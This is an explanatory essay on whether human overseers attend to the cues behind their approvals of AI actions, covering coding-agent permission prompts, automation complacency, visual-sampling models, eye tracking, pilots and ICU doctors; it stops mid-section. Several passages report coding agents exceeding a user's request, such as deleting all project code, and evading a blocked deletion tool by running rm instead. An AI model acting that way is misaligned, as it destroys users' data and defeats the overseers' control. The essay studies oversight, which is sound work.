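# Whether human overseers attend to the cues on which they approve AI actions

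## What an approval is supposed to rest on

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Researchers have studied human oversight of automated systems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems.

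Oversight often takes the form of an approval. The system proposes something, such as a diagnosis, a repair order or a computer command, and waits for a person, the overseer, to accept or reject it. This guards against a bad proposal only if the overseer has attended to the information that distinguishes it from a good one. Research on whether overseers do so, and how anyone else could find out, began with pilots and control-room operators and now includes people who supervise AI agents.

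### A permission request

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Before some of these commands, the surrounding software asks the user for permission. Suppose a biologist is using a coding agent to analyse an experiment. Early in the session she wrote: "Delete the files you created while testing, and nothing else." An hour later, the software asks her to approve `rm -rf results`, which deletes the folder `results` and everything in it without further confirmation. The folder holds the agent's test output and four months of her measurements. The prompt gives the folder's location, a link to its contents, and the explanation that the agent is removing its temporary test output. Her original request is still in the conversation above the prompt.

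She has four cues, meaning pieces of available information that bear on whether she should approve. The command shows that a whole folder will be deleted, which is alarming or routine depending on the folder. The folder's contents show that the deletion would include her measurements. The original request shows that she never authorised that; if she had written "clear out `results`, I have a backup", the same command on the same folder would be fine. The agent's stated reason doesn't help, because it would read the same whether or not the measurements were there, and it comes from the agent whose judgment is in question. A cue is decisive if nobody can tell the wrong action from a right one without it, so the command, the folder and the request are each decisive. Verification means checking a proposal against information other than the proposal itself, which she does by comparing it with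 the folder and the request, not by rereading the agent's explanation.

The biologist is invented, but similar problems have occurred in practice. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which deals with how software practitioners make permission decisions, makes the general point that agents can respect permission boundaries while exceeding the scope of the task. An overseer can then detect the excess only by comparing the action with the task as the user gave it.

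Other harmful commands have other decisive cues. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads a bare tilde as shorthand for that directory. The request and the reason could both have been fine, since the error was a single character in the command. Even a close reading of `python3 setup.py` would not show whether it is harmful. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so the overseer would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

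A cue can also make a harmless command look bad. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file outside the current folder. Codex then asks permission to run a dense script that checks whether the file exists, edits it in place and searches it afterwards. Someone who had forgotten the request might well refuse, even though the script changes only one word.

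### From cue to decision

Five steps lead from a cue to a justified decision:

1. The cue is available: the overseer can get at it when she has to decide.
2. She looks at it, or opens it if it is not already on the screen.
3. She takes in its content.
4. She understands what the content means for the proposed action.
5. Her decision follows from what she has understood.

People do not go through these steps in order, since understanding one cue often prompts them to look for another, but for any single cue each step depends on the ones above it. The biologist's approval can fail at any step, and the software records the same click on "Allow" wherever it fails.

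Whether the cues are available depends mostly on the designer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what approval prompts display. The barest show only "Allow this action?" with no context, which is the default in the agent Manus and in ChatGPT Actions. Claude Code by default displays the raw command, from which technical users can judge the action but non-technical users typically cannot. Some systems, including Gemini CLI, add an explanation of the risk. Others preview the exact changes, but usually for file edits, and most prompts in production are a raw command on a single line. The biologist could still look up the folder in that command and scroll back to her request, so the cues are available to her with extra effort.

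A prompt about a single command also tends to leave out what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might copy a password file into a project folder in the morning and ask to upload the folder in the afternoon. The upload would seem unobjectionable to an overseer who didn't know the folder contained the password file.

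Even with everything back in front of her, the biologist may fail to look. She has clicked "Allow" thirty times today, and her eyes go straight to the button, never to the folder's name, and she doesn't open the link. Or she may look at the name without taking it in while she thinks about the next paragraph of her article, and ten seconds later she could not say which folder it was.

An overseer can read every word of a request and still misunderstand it. She may not know that `rm -rf` deletes everything in the folder. Or she may know this, and know what she keeps in `results`, but assume the command deletes only temporary files because the agent mentioned them. In that case she has relied on the agent's stated reason, which is worthless for verification, instead of checking what the command would delete.

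An overseer can rightly conclude that she should refuse an action and still click "Allow", perhaps because she has a deadline or assumes that the agent has made a copy. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against taking repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. She may also doubt that refusing would achieve much. The same paper notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial, and Zhong and colleagues cite reports in which the software blocked an agent's built-in deletion tool and the agent used the `rm` command instead. According to Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on understanding when to act and having the control to carry the action out. Where overseers have responsibility without that control, oversight produces an illusion of human control. Even when an approval is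 well founded, the computer may execute a different action from the one the user approved, according to work by Wang cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

If the folder had held only test output, a biologist who clicked "Allow" without reading anything would have made the correct decision, but her approval would have been just as unfounded. This case is easy to overlook because nothing bad happens.

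### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Research on automation has older names for some of these failures, including automation complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of it share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, she does so less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance suffers. If the biologist writes her article while the agent works, glances at every tenth prompt and lets a bad one through, she fits the description, provided someone has specified how many prompts she should have read.

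Some researchers have held that complacency can be inferred only when an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues object that this is somewhat circular, because it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. It would also make complacency depend on luck, since if two people checked equally little, only the one who happened to get a faulty command would count as complacent. The alternative is to compare actual monitoring with an optimal rate, but working out that rate is a separate problem. Without it, it is hard to call someone complacent for turning from a very reliable system to work that needs more attention. Merritt and colleagues accept that this may be rational, though it can delay or prevent the discovery of errors.

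Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The term goes back to Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people basing decisions on automatically generated advice without thoroughly analyzing all the information available to them. The biologist shows this bias when she accepts the agent's claim that the folder contains temporary output without opening it.

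Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a system's recommendation when it is wrong, such as approving `rm -rf results`. An omission error is failing to act when the situation calls for action. Merritt and colleagues describe it as failure to act on an accurate signal, while work on decision aids generally means overlooking a problem because the aid gave no alert. Coding agents make this second form of omission easy because their software lets some commands run without a prompt. It decides which ones by the text of the command, which is a poor guide to what the command will do to the files. A user who assumes all is well because no prompt appeared may never look at what such a command has done.

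Researchers used to study complacency and bias separately, complacency in people watching automated processes and bias in people taking automated advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of both to identify the cognitive processes involved, and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. On their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention, and she attends to the manual tasks and leaves the automation unwatched. A person can also make a commission error, which means following a machine's wrong advice, because she never looked at any other evidence. In that case the error comes from a lapse of attention like the complacent monitor's, though commission errors had seemed to come from a bias in judgment,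 with the person considering all the evidence and giving the advice too much weight.

The overlap is only partial. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three routes to a commission error. The overseer may cross-check incompletely and not look at some of the information. She may look at contradictory information without taking it in. Or she may take it in but discount it, as when she opens the folder, sees her measurements, notices the conflict and goes with the agent anyway. Discounting is automation bias in the strict sense of a decision bias, and looking more would not prevent it.

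Neither term fits every bad approval. If the prompt conceals what a command will do and the overseer has no practical way to find out, her approval is uninformed even though she monitored as much as she could. It would also be odd to call a user complacent if she reads `rm -rf` carefully but does not know what it means.

### Which record bears on which step

The click is the same in all these cases, so finding out what an approval rested on requires other evidence, and each kind gives only part of the answer.

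| Step | Records that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is available | A recording of what the screen displayed and what the overseer could open | Whether she looked |
| She looks at it or opens it | Eye tracking; interaction logs | Whether the content registered |
| She takes it in | Time spent on the cue before deciding; recall questions | Whether she saw what it meant for the action |
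| She understands it | Her own explanation of what the action would do; checks aimed at a specific risk | Whether she acted on it |
| The decision follows | Her responses to planted errors | Which step failed, if she missed one |

In eye tracking, a camera-based device records where a person's eyes point. The researcher marks out areas of interest on the display, such as the command, the folder name and the explanation, then measures the number of fixations (short periods when the eyes rest on one place) and the dwell time (the total time the eyes spend in an area) for each. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what the user opened, clicked, typed, ran, approved or rejected. It can establish that the biologist opened the folder, but not that she read a folder name that was on the screen all along, because reading it takes no click.

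Experimenters can get round this by hiding the cues. Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid proposes a diagnosis for each fault. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, but each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then remains visible for ten seconds. The log of clicks therefore shows what the operator looked at. This measure is slightly artificial, because a click takes more effort than a glance, and people may check less when checking takes more effort.

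Response time and recall are better evidence of what the overseer took in. An overseer who approves a long script half a second after it appears cannot have read it carefully, though a longer pause does not prove that she did, because she may have been answering the telephone. Asking her afterwards which folder the script would have deleted is a more direct test, but it probably works best once, because she will look out for folder names from then on.

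*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers working with a coding agent, distinguishes three things that are often all called oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they have been, measured by ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is observable action that seeks evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as inspecting code, returning to the requirements or running an extra test. Effective oversight is whether the person found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. A rating is evidence of what the overseer believes about her own checking, and that belief may be mistaken at any of the five steps. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that activity is ambiguous too, because someone who keeps interacting may be taking routine actions with little evaluation, while someone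 who gives hardly any input may be reading closely.

To test whether overseers attend to the cues, experimenters plant errors, which are wrong actions inserted on purpose, and measure how often overseers catch them. Harmless commands cannot show who is paying attention, because attentive and inattentive overseers both correctly approve them. The planted errors must be mixed with correct actions, since an overseer who refused everything would catch every error without reading anything. The available cues must also be able to reveal the error. If an experimenter hid malicious code in a script and gave overseers no way to open it, the experiment would measure what the approval prompt leaves out rather than how closely overseers read it.

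## Which cues a careful overseer would check, and how often

Suppose an eye tracker shows that the biologist looked at the file or folder name in only three of her thirty permission prompts. Whether that was careless depends on what the prompts asked for. If the other twenty-seven asked to list files or rerun a harmless test, three looks may have been enough. If all thirty asked to delete a folder, she took a risk twenty-seven times. We therefore have to say what good monitoring would have been before we can call hers poor.

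Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators should be judged against how often an optimal monitor would look. Even an optimal monitor would miss some failures, because one instrument can go out of range and come back while she reads another. They wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance), and added that the fault may lie in the design of the system.

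Finding the best way to divide attention requires a way to score the alternatives. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to the way participants divide their attention and compares it with that of the best available strategy. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation received a higher penalty for their monitoring. The optimal strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the view, accepted by Merritt and colleagues, that monitoring a very reliable aid less may be rational. Whether people count as complacent under such a model depends heavily on which penalties it includes.

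### How often to look at something that changes

The best-known standard for how often to look comes from John Senders, who studied people watching banks of dials in the 1960s. His rule is that an observer must look at a dial at least 2W times a second to keep track of its pointer. W is the dial's bandwidth, the highest frequency in hertz (cycles per second) at which the pointer fluctuates.

The rule rests on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from signal processing. If a pointer swings up and back once every 20 seconds, a frequency of 0.05 hertz, someone who looks exactly once every 20 seconds sees it in the same place each time and concludes that it isn't moving. She needs at least two looks per cycle to follow the swing, which is why the rule has a factor of two. For this pointer, that means 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 looks a second, or one every 10 seconds. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 hertz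 needs about one look a second. If she can read the pointer's speed as well as its position, she learns more from each look and needs only half as many, or W looks a second. For the first pointer, that is one look every 20 seconds.

People follow the rule only roughly. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders first had five undergraduates watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. They looked at a dial of bandwidth W hertz 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, slightly more often than the rule predicts. In later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, two of them very slow, and their rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. They therefore looked at a 0.05-hertz dial about every five seconds, twice as often as the rule predicts, and at a 0.48-hertz dial about every two seconds, half as often as predicted. Senders suspected that the students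 kept forgetting where the slow pointers stood, and that remembering them took attention from the fast ones.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students, who watched 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. The relation between a dial's bandwidth and how much the students looked at it was almost exactly as Senders had reported. But the students caught only about half the crossings, 48 per cent in their first video and 51 per cent in their last. They did worst on the slowest dial, at 31 per cent, although they looked at it more than twice as often as the rule requires.

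So looking as often as the theorem requires does not guarantee detection. One reason is that the theorem is about reconstructing a whole movement from all the samples, including later ones. But the students had to respond within half a second of a crossing, using only what they had seen up to then.

They also did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more often at fast-moving pointers. This is sensible, since a reading close to the threshold is a reason to look again soon. But it complicates the use of 2W as a standard, because that rule suits an observer who knows how fast a dial tends to move but not where its pointer is now. Someone who last saw the pointer far from the threshold and barely moving can wait longer without neglecting the dial.

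Senders's rule also assumes that every dial is equally important, which was true in the threshold-crossing task but isn't in most real work. Eisma and colleagues describe a model by Carbonell that drops this assumption. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, any of which may go out of range in the meantime. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the greatest risk, meaning the harm that would result if it went out of range multiplied by the probability that it will. That probability grows with the time since the last look. A gauge that changes slowly can therefore deserve more looks than one that changes quickly, if its going out of range would do much more harm.

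### What draws people's eyes

These rules prescribe where an observer should look. Christopher Wickens and colleagues built a model of where people do look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its additive form it reads:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the probability that a person looks at area A of a display, and the lowercase letters are the weights on each term. In practice the sum works as a score for comparing areas.

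- **Salience (S)** is how far the area stands out from its background. A bright "Allow" button has a lot of it and a folder name in small grey type has little.
- **Effort (EF)** is the eye or head movement it takes to get there. It has a minus sign because people avoid it. For a permission prompt one could reasonably add clicking and scrolling.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often the person expects something to change or happen there. It corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
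- **Value (V)** is how much it matters to notice what happens there, or what it would cost to miss it.

Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, so an area where nothing ever happens gets no looks, no matter how important an event there would be.

An observer guided only by expectancy and value would monitor well, looking where important things are likely to happen, much as in Carbonell's model. Salience and effort are distractions because they draw the eyes to whatever is bright or near, whether or not it bears on the decision. A designer can make them harmless by putting the important information in a prominent, convenient place, but then good monitoring depends partly on the display rather than on the overseer alone.

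The dial experiment suggests how much the effort of moving the eyes matters. Eisma and colleagues rearranged the same six bandwidths across the screen. With the fastest dials in the middle, looks per second rose with bandwidth at a slope of 1.00W, which is the rule's slope for someone who can read speed as well as position. In the arrangement that demanded the most eye movement, with the fastest dial in a corner and the two slowest in the middle, the slope fell to 0.44W. The students then looked at the slowest dial about twice as often as before, apparently because it lay between the others. They caught 53 per cent of crossings in the easiest arrangement and 48 per cent in the hardest, so the distortion in their looking lowered their performance only slightly.

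Effort fits slightly awkwardly in the distracting pair, because overseers also have good reason to limit it. An overseer who doesn't open a forty-page log for a trivial command is avoiding effort and still monitoring well. Effort distorts monitoring when it makes her skip a check that would have been worth doing.

Expectancy can also mislead. The model uses what the observer expects, and after thirty harmless prompts in a row she learns to expect nothing harmful. Her attention is then guided by expectancy, as it should be in good monitoring, but her estimate is wrong.

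The model also shows why a researcher cannot infer a cue's importance from how often someone looks at it. Fitts and colleagues recorded 40 pilots during landings and used the number of fixations per second on an instrument to measure its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Nobody could check this, because Fitts's team had not recorded what the instruments displayed. A count of the biologist's looks at the "Allow" button would have the same weakness.

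### When a single check is worth its cost

A permission prompt differs from a dial in that it announces when to look. The biologist has to decide what to open before she clicks, and how long to spend on it. She can weigh this with the same ingredients as Carbonell's model, using four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- d, the chance that the check would reveal the harm if it is there
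- L, the loss if a harmful action goes through
- c, the cost of the check

If she approves without checking, her expected loss is pL. If she checks first, she pays c for certain, and a harmful action still slips past with probability p(1 − d), so her expected loss is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper course when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), the check would expose half of the harmful ones (d = 0.5), and a harmful command would take ten hours to repair (L = 10 hours). The product is 0.005 hours, or 18 seconds, which justifies a five-second look into the folder but not a two-minute reading of the script. This assumes that she refuses whenever the check exposes a harm, and that checking never leads her to refuse a harmless command. If it sometimes does, as it might with a dense script that changes a single word, c should include the time lost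 to mistaken refusals.

The factor d is easy to forget. Rereading the agent's stated reason catches almost no errors, so its d is roughly zero and the check isn't worthwhile however large the possible loss. For a second check, d covers only the errors the first would have missed, so opening the same folder twice does not double the protection.

Most of the variation comes from L. Suppose the folder holds four months of measurements that the biologist could repeat in about 700 working hours. With p and d unchanged, she can justify up to 21 minutes of checking. If she has a backup that takes ten minutes to restore, the same calculation justifies only 0.3 seconds, so she may as well click "Allow" without checking. How long she should spend checking the same command on the same folder therefore depends on whether the deletion can be undone.

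If the measurements came from a patient who has since died, she cannot repeat them, so L can no longer be a repair time. It has to be the number of hours she would give up to avoid the loss. If that number is 10,000, five hours of checking would be justified, but copying the folder first is plainly better than spending that long inspecting it. Expected value may also be the wrong guide here. It makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 hours equal to a certain loss of ten, and someone whose career would end with the larger loss has good reason to check for longer than the formula implies.

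The overseer has to estimate p herself, and her estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the loss is again ten hours and a check takes six seconds. If she believes that one command in ten thousand is harmful, the check appears to be worth 1.8 seconds, so she skips it. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the check was worth 18 seconds, and skipping it loses her an average of 12 seconds per approval, or three hours and twenty minutes over a thousand approvals.

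She can also overestimate the risk. If she believes one command in a hundred is harmful, she will accept a one-minute check that is worth only 18 seconds of her time, and over a thousand approvals she wastes more than eleven hours. In these examples the nervous overseer does worse than the trusting one. But she is more likely to correct herself, because she notices the lost time every day, while the trusting overseer notices nothing until a harmful command gets through.

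Experience corrects p slowly. Even if one command in a hundred were harmful, an overseer would have a better than one-in-three chance of approving a hundred in a row without harm. And if she hasn't been checking, some of the approvals she counts as harmless may have done harm that hasn't been discovered yet. People draw conclusions from much shorter records. Aerossurance recounts a near miss between a train and track workers at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. The team had already walked back from the site once without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch.

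All of them agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, prefers to ask whether people in such cases failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. In terms of the threshold, a person who fails to perceive the risk underestimates p or L, while a person who accepts it may estimate both correctly but value her own time highly. Both skip the check, so a record of where they looked would not show which of the two had happened.

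A single p for all commands is crude in any case, because reading the command takes only a second or two and changes the estimate. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful overall, but one in fifty is harmful among those that delete a whole folder, then seeing `rm -rf` raises the justified checking time from 18 seconds to six minutes. A careful overseer therefore glances at every command and investigates a few, just as the students looked more at dials whose pointers were near the threshold.

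### Decisive cues and useful ones

The threshold determines how much checking is worthwhile but not which cues to check. Researchers identify those through task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and lists the information each step requires. To find the decisive cues, one can pair each wrong action the system might propose with the right action that most resembles it, and ask what information differs between the two. A cue that shifts the odds without settling whether the action is right is useful but not decisive. For example, the agent's two mistakes this morning are useful to the biologist because they raise p, but they don't show her what is in the folder.

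This works well for a process with known faults. The simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used can break down in nine ways, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve, a valve stuck open and a defective sensor. Each fault has its own symptoms. The master alarm comes on for every fault, so it shows that something has failed but cannot confirm a diagnosis. To verify most diagnoses, the operator needs to open two to four specific readings, depending on the complexity of the fault. For the most complex faults, she also has to intervene in the system and watch how it responds. With this list of checks, the experimenters could judge whether each participant had fully verified a diagnosis before accepting it.

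Nobody can write that list for a coding agent. There is no fixed set of errors it can make, and whether an action is an error depends on the user's request, which changes between sessions and is often vague. For example, "Clean up the project" doesn't specify which files the user wants to keep. The decisive cue may also be well outside the prompt, as with the copied password file.

An analyst can still identify some of the cues by sorting actions into types. Before a deletion, an overseer needs to know what the folder contains, whether the request covers it and whether a copy exists. Before an upload, she needs to know what is leaving the computer and where it is going. These questions cover many ordinary cases, but they would miss the stray tilde that deleted a user's home directory. An analyst would list that cue only if she had already thought of the error. A survey of what developers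 usually check would not solve this problem, because it would record their bad habits along with their good ones.

Even with a good list of cues, a researcher can misjudge overseers, because there may be several ways to learn the same thing. The decisive cue for the biologist is what the `results` folder contains. She can learn this by opening the link in the prompt, by listing the files in a terminal or by remembering that she put her measurements there last week. A researcher who counted only clicks on the link would wrongly mark her as negligent if she used either of the other two ways.

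Experimenters avoid part of the difficulty by planting the error themselves, so they know which cue exposes it. An investigator who arrives after a real loss also knows what went wrong, but that knowledge makes it harder to judge the overseer fairly. The biologist had thirty prompts, most of them harmless, and did not know which one mattered. Now that the measurements are gone, the link to the folder seems like the obvious thing to have opened. To judge her fairly, the investigator has to use the p and L that she could reasonably have estimated before she clicked.

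## What eye tracking shows about supervisors

An investigator has to know whether the biologist looked at the folder's name before judging whether she should have read it. A log of her clicks can't show that. An eye tracker can help, though the equipment and the way people see both limit what it can show.

### From a camera image to a look

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film them. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, and software measures the offset between the two in every frame. To calibrate the tracker, the researcher has the person look at several markers in known positions on the screen, and the software matches offsets to positions. It can then estimate where the person is looking in each frame.

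An eye tracker that films 60 frames a second records a gaze position about every 17 milliseconds. The eyes rest in one place and then jump to another, and people take in almost no detail during the jumps. The software therefore uses the speed of the gaze to separate the rests, called fixations, from the jumps, called saccades.

Researchers also have to decide how long a look must last to count. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of people watching video from two robots and counted a look at a camera view only if it lasted at least 100 milliseconds. A gaze that went from view A to view C, with only 80 milliseconds on view B in between, counted as a shift from A to C. This minimum is reasonable for a video feed, but a different one would give a different number of looks from the same recording.

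The researcher can then calculate several measures for each area of interest. Suppose the biologist looks at the command for half a second, the agent's explanation for three seconds and the "Allow" button for half a second. She clicks, and a second later she glances at her original request for 0.3 seconds. Her dwell time on the explanation is ten times that on the request. Her time to first look at the request, counted from when the prompt appears, is about five seconds. The order of looks is the most informative measure here, because it shows that she looked at the request only after approving the command. Total dwell time for the whole session would count that glance as if she had checked the request before approving.

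### Telling one line from the next

Researchers state a tracker's accuracy as an angle, because the same angular error spans a greater distance on a screen that is farther away. Good laboratory trackers are typically accurate to about half a degree. Tracking glasses are more often off by one or two degrees, especially if they slip, and webcam trackers by several. These figures are rough, and accuracy varies a lot between people and tends to get worse during a session.

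At a normal viewing distance of 60 centimetres, one degree of visual angle covers about 10.5 millimetres of screen. On a 27-inch monitor with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a line of code 20 pixels high takes up 6.2 millimetres. If the biologist looks at the middle of a line, a vertical error of more than 3.1 millimetres, or about 0.3 degrees, puts her recorded gaze on the line above or below.

| Tracker | Assumed error | Error on the screen | In lines of code |
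|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.5° | 5 mm | 0.8 |
| Glasses | 1.5° | 16 mm | 2.5 |
| Webcam | 4° | 42 mm | 6.7 |

Even the laboratory tracker will therefore sometimes record her as reading the wrong line. It could probably detect whether she looked at the word `results`, which is nearly two centimetres wide at this size, but not whether she looked at the stray tilde that deleted a user's home directory. A better camera would not entirely solve the problem, because someone looking at one line can also make out parts of the lines around it. The part of the eye that sees fine detail covers roughly two degrees, or about two centimetres of this screen.

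Experimenters can space out the parts of an approval prompt to make it easier to tell which one a supervisor is looking at. If the command, the explanation and the folder link are four centimetres apart, a laboratory tracker or good eye-tracking glasses can distinguish between them, though a webcam often can't. But this makes the prompt roomier than the ones people see at work, which may change how they read it.

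### What a gaze record leaves out

People can pay attention to something without looking straight at it. The biologist may notice a red warning at the edge of her screen while her eyes are on the command, and an eye tracker would record no look at the warning. But she could not read a folder name in small grey type that way. If the tracker records no fixation near small text, that is fairly good evidence that she did not read it on that occasion, although she may have remembered it from earlier.

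A fixation is weaker evidence that she did read it, because the recording would look much the same if she was thinking about her article. A long fixation is especially hard to interpret, because people may look at something for a long time when it interests them, when it confuses them or when they are thinking about something else.

Zhou and colleagues note that eye tracking alone cannot determine why a person's gaze shifted. Their tool therefore replays a person's own gaze over the video so that she can explain why she left one camera view and why she went to the other. It uses only the last five minutes of the session, partly because people forget. She is still explaining after the fact, and may give a plausible reason even if she does not know what drew her eyes.

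### Pilots and the autopilot's mode

An airliner's autopilot has many modes. In one it may climb at whatever rate keeps the speed constant, and in another it may follow a planned path. A small display shows the active mode in a few letters. These letters are often the decisive cue for the pilots, because the autopilot sometimes changes mode without a command from them, and a pilot who is wrong about the mode will mispredict what the aircraft does next.

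In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) studied how pilots monitor this display. They had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a full simulator through a one-hour scenario with several events that made the automation hard to follow. They recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions and examined how well the pilots understood the automation.

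The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify the modes they had selected themselves and often missed changes the autopilot made on its own. Wickens's SEEV model would predict some of this. Speed and altitude change constantly, while the mode display seldom changes and is small, so it scores low on both expectancy and salience.

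In other cases the pilots did not process the mode display deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues attributed the problems partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the more complex modes. A reminder to look at the display more often would not help a pilot who has looked at it but doesn't know what the mode does. The eye tracker could show that a pilot had looked, but the researchers needed the other two kinds of data to find out how he had interpreted the display.

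### Doctors given unsafe doses

The pilots had to watch for changes, but doctors who receive an AI recommendation are more like the biologist, because they have a proposal to accept or refuse. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The room had a mannequin as the patient, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, an experimenter playing a nurse, and a large screen for the AI.

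Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examined the patient and the records, then chose doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The experimenters had written all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were dangerously high or low, for example a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves.

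The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract states that 92 per cent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the doctors let about 13 through, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme and acknowledge that this may overstate how often doctors would stop bad advice. The 29 per cent is harder to interpret because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. Some of them may have stopped a safe dose because they preferred another.

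*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 intensive-care doctors from the same experiment. Festor and colleagues call it a sister paper, and the 19 of their 38 doctors with usable gaze recordings, 13 men and six women, match the group it describes. The two papers therefore cannot confirm each other's gaze results. The gaze analysis excluded the other 19 doctors because the glasses could not track their pupils, the calibration failed or the connection broke. Only 32 per cent of the doctors with gaze data were senior, compared with 55 per cent of all 38.

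The glasses had two cameras pointed at the eyes and a third that filmed what the doctor saw. Square printed codes around the room let the software find the chart, the monitor, the mannequin and the screen in the footage as the doctor walked about. These areas were large and far apart, so a gaze error of a degree or two mattered much less than it would for lines of code.

#### Where they looked

The doctors fixated on the AI's screen about 960 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 700 times when it was safe, an increase of 37 per cent. The extra looks may have come after the doctors had already noticed the problem, since a doctor who sees an absurd dose is likely to look again. The increase therefore doesn't show that looking more helped them catch the bad advice.

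The doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors showed no outward sign of wanting to "debug" the recommendation. Another explanation is that they didn't need to look again, because they had just examined the patient and settled on a dose of their own. They already had the decisive cues when the AI's proposal arrived, and could check its dose against their own from memory. The biologist sees the agent's command first and has no answer of her own to compare it with, so we can infer little from this result about whether people in her position go back to the evidence. With gaze data from 19 doctors, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest increase.

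The choice of measure also affects which cues doctors appear to attend to. A large object gets more looks than a small one even if a person's eyes wander at random, so Nagendran and colleagues compared the share of gaze each area received with the share of the doctor's view it took up. The vital-signs monitor received 12.5 times as much gaze as chance would give it, the AI's screen 6.5 times and the paper chart only 1.6 times. But the doctors may have read the chart more intently than anything else in the room. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about six times a minute while looking at the chart and about 20 times a minute while looking at the AI's screen.

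#### Whether the explanations helped

Next to each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the dose's predicted effect on the patient's risk of dying, the five facts about the patient that most influenced the recommendation, and the three past cases that most influenced it. Developers often hope such explanations will help people spot bad advice.

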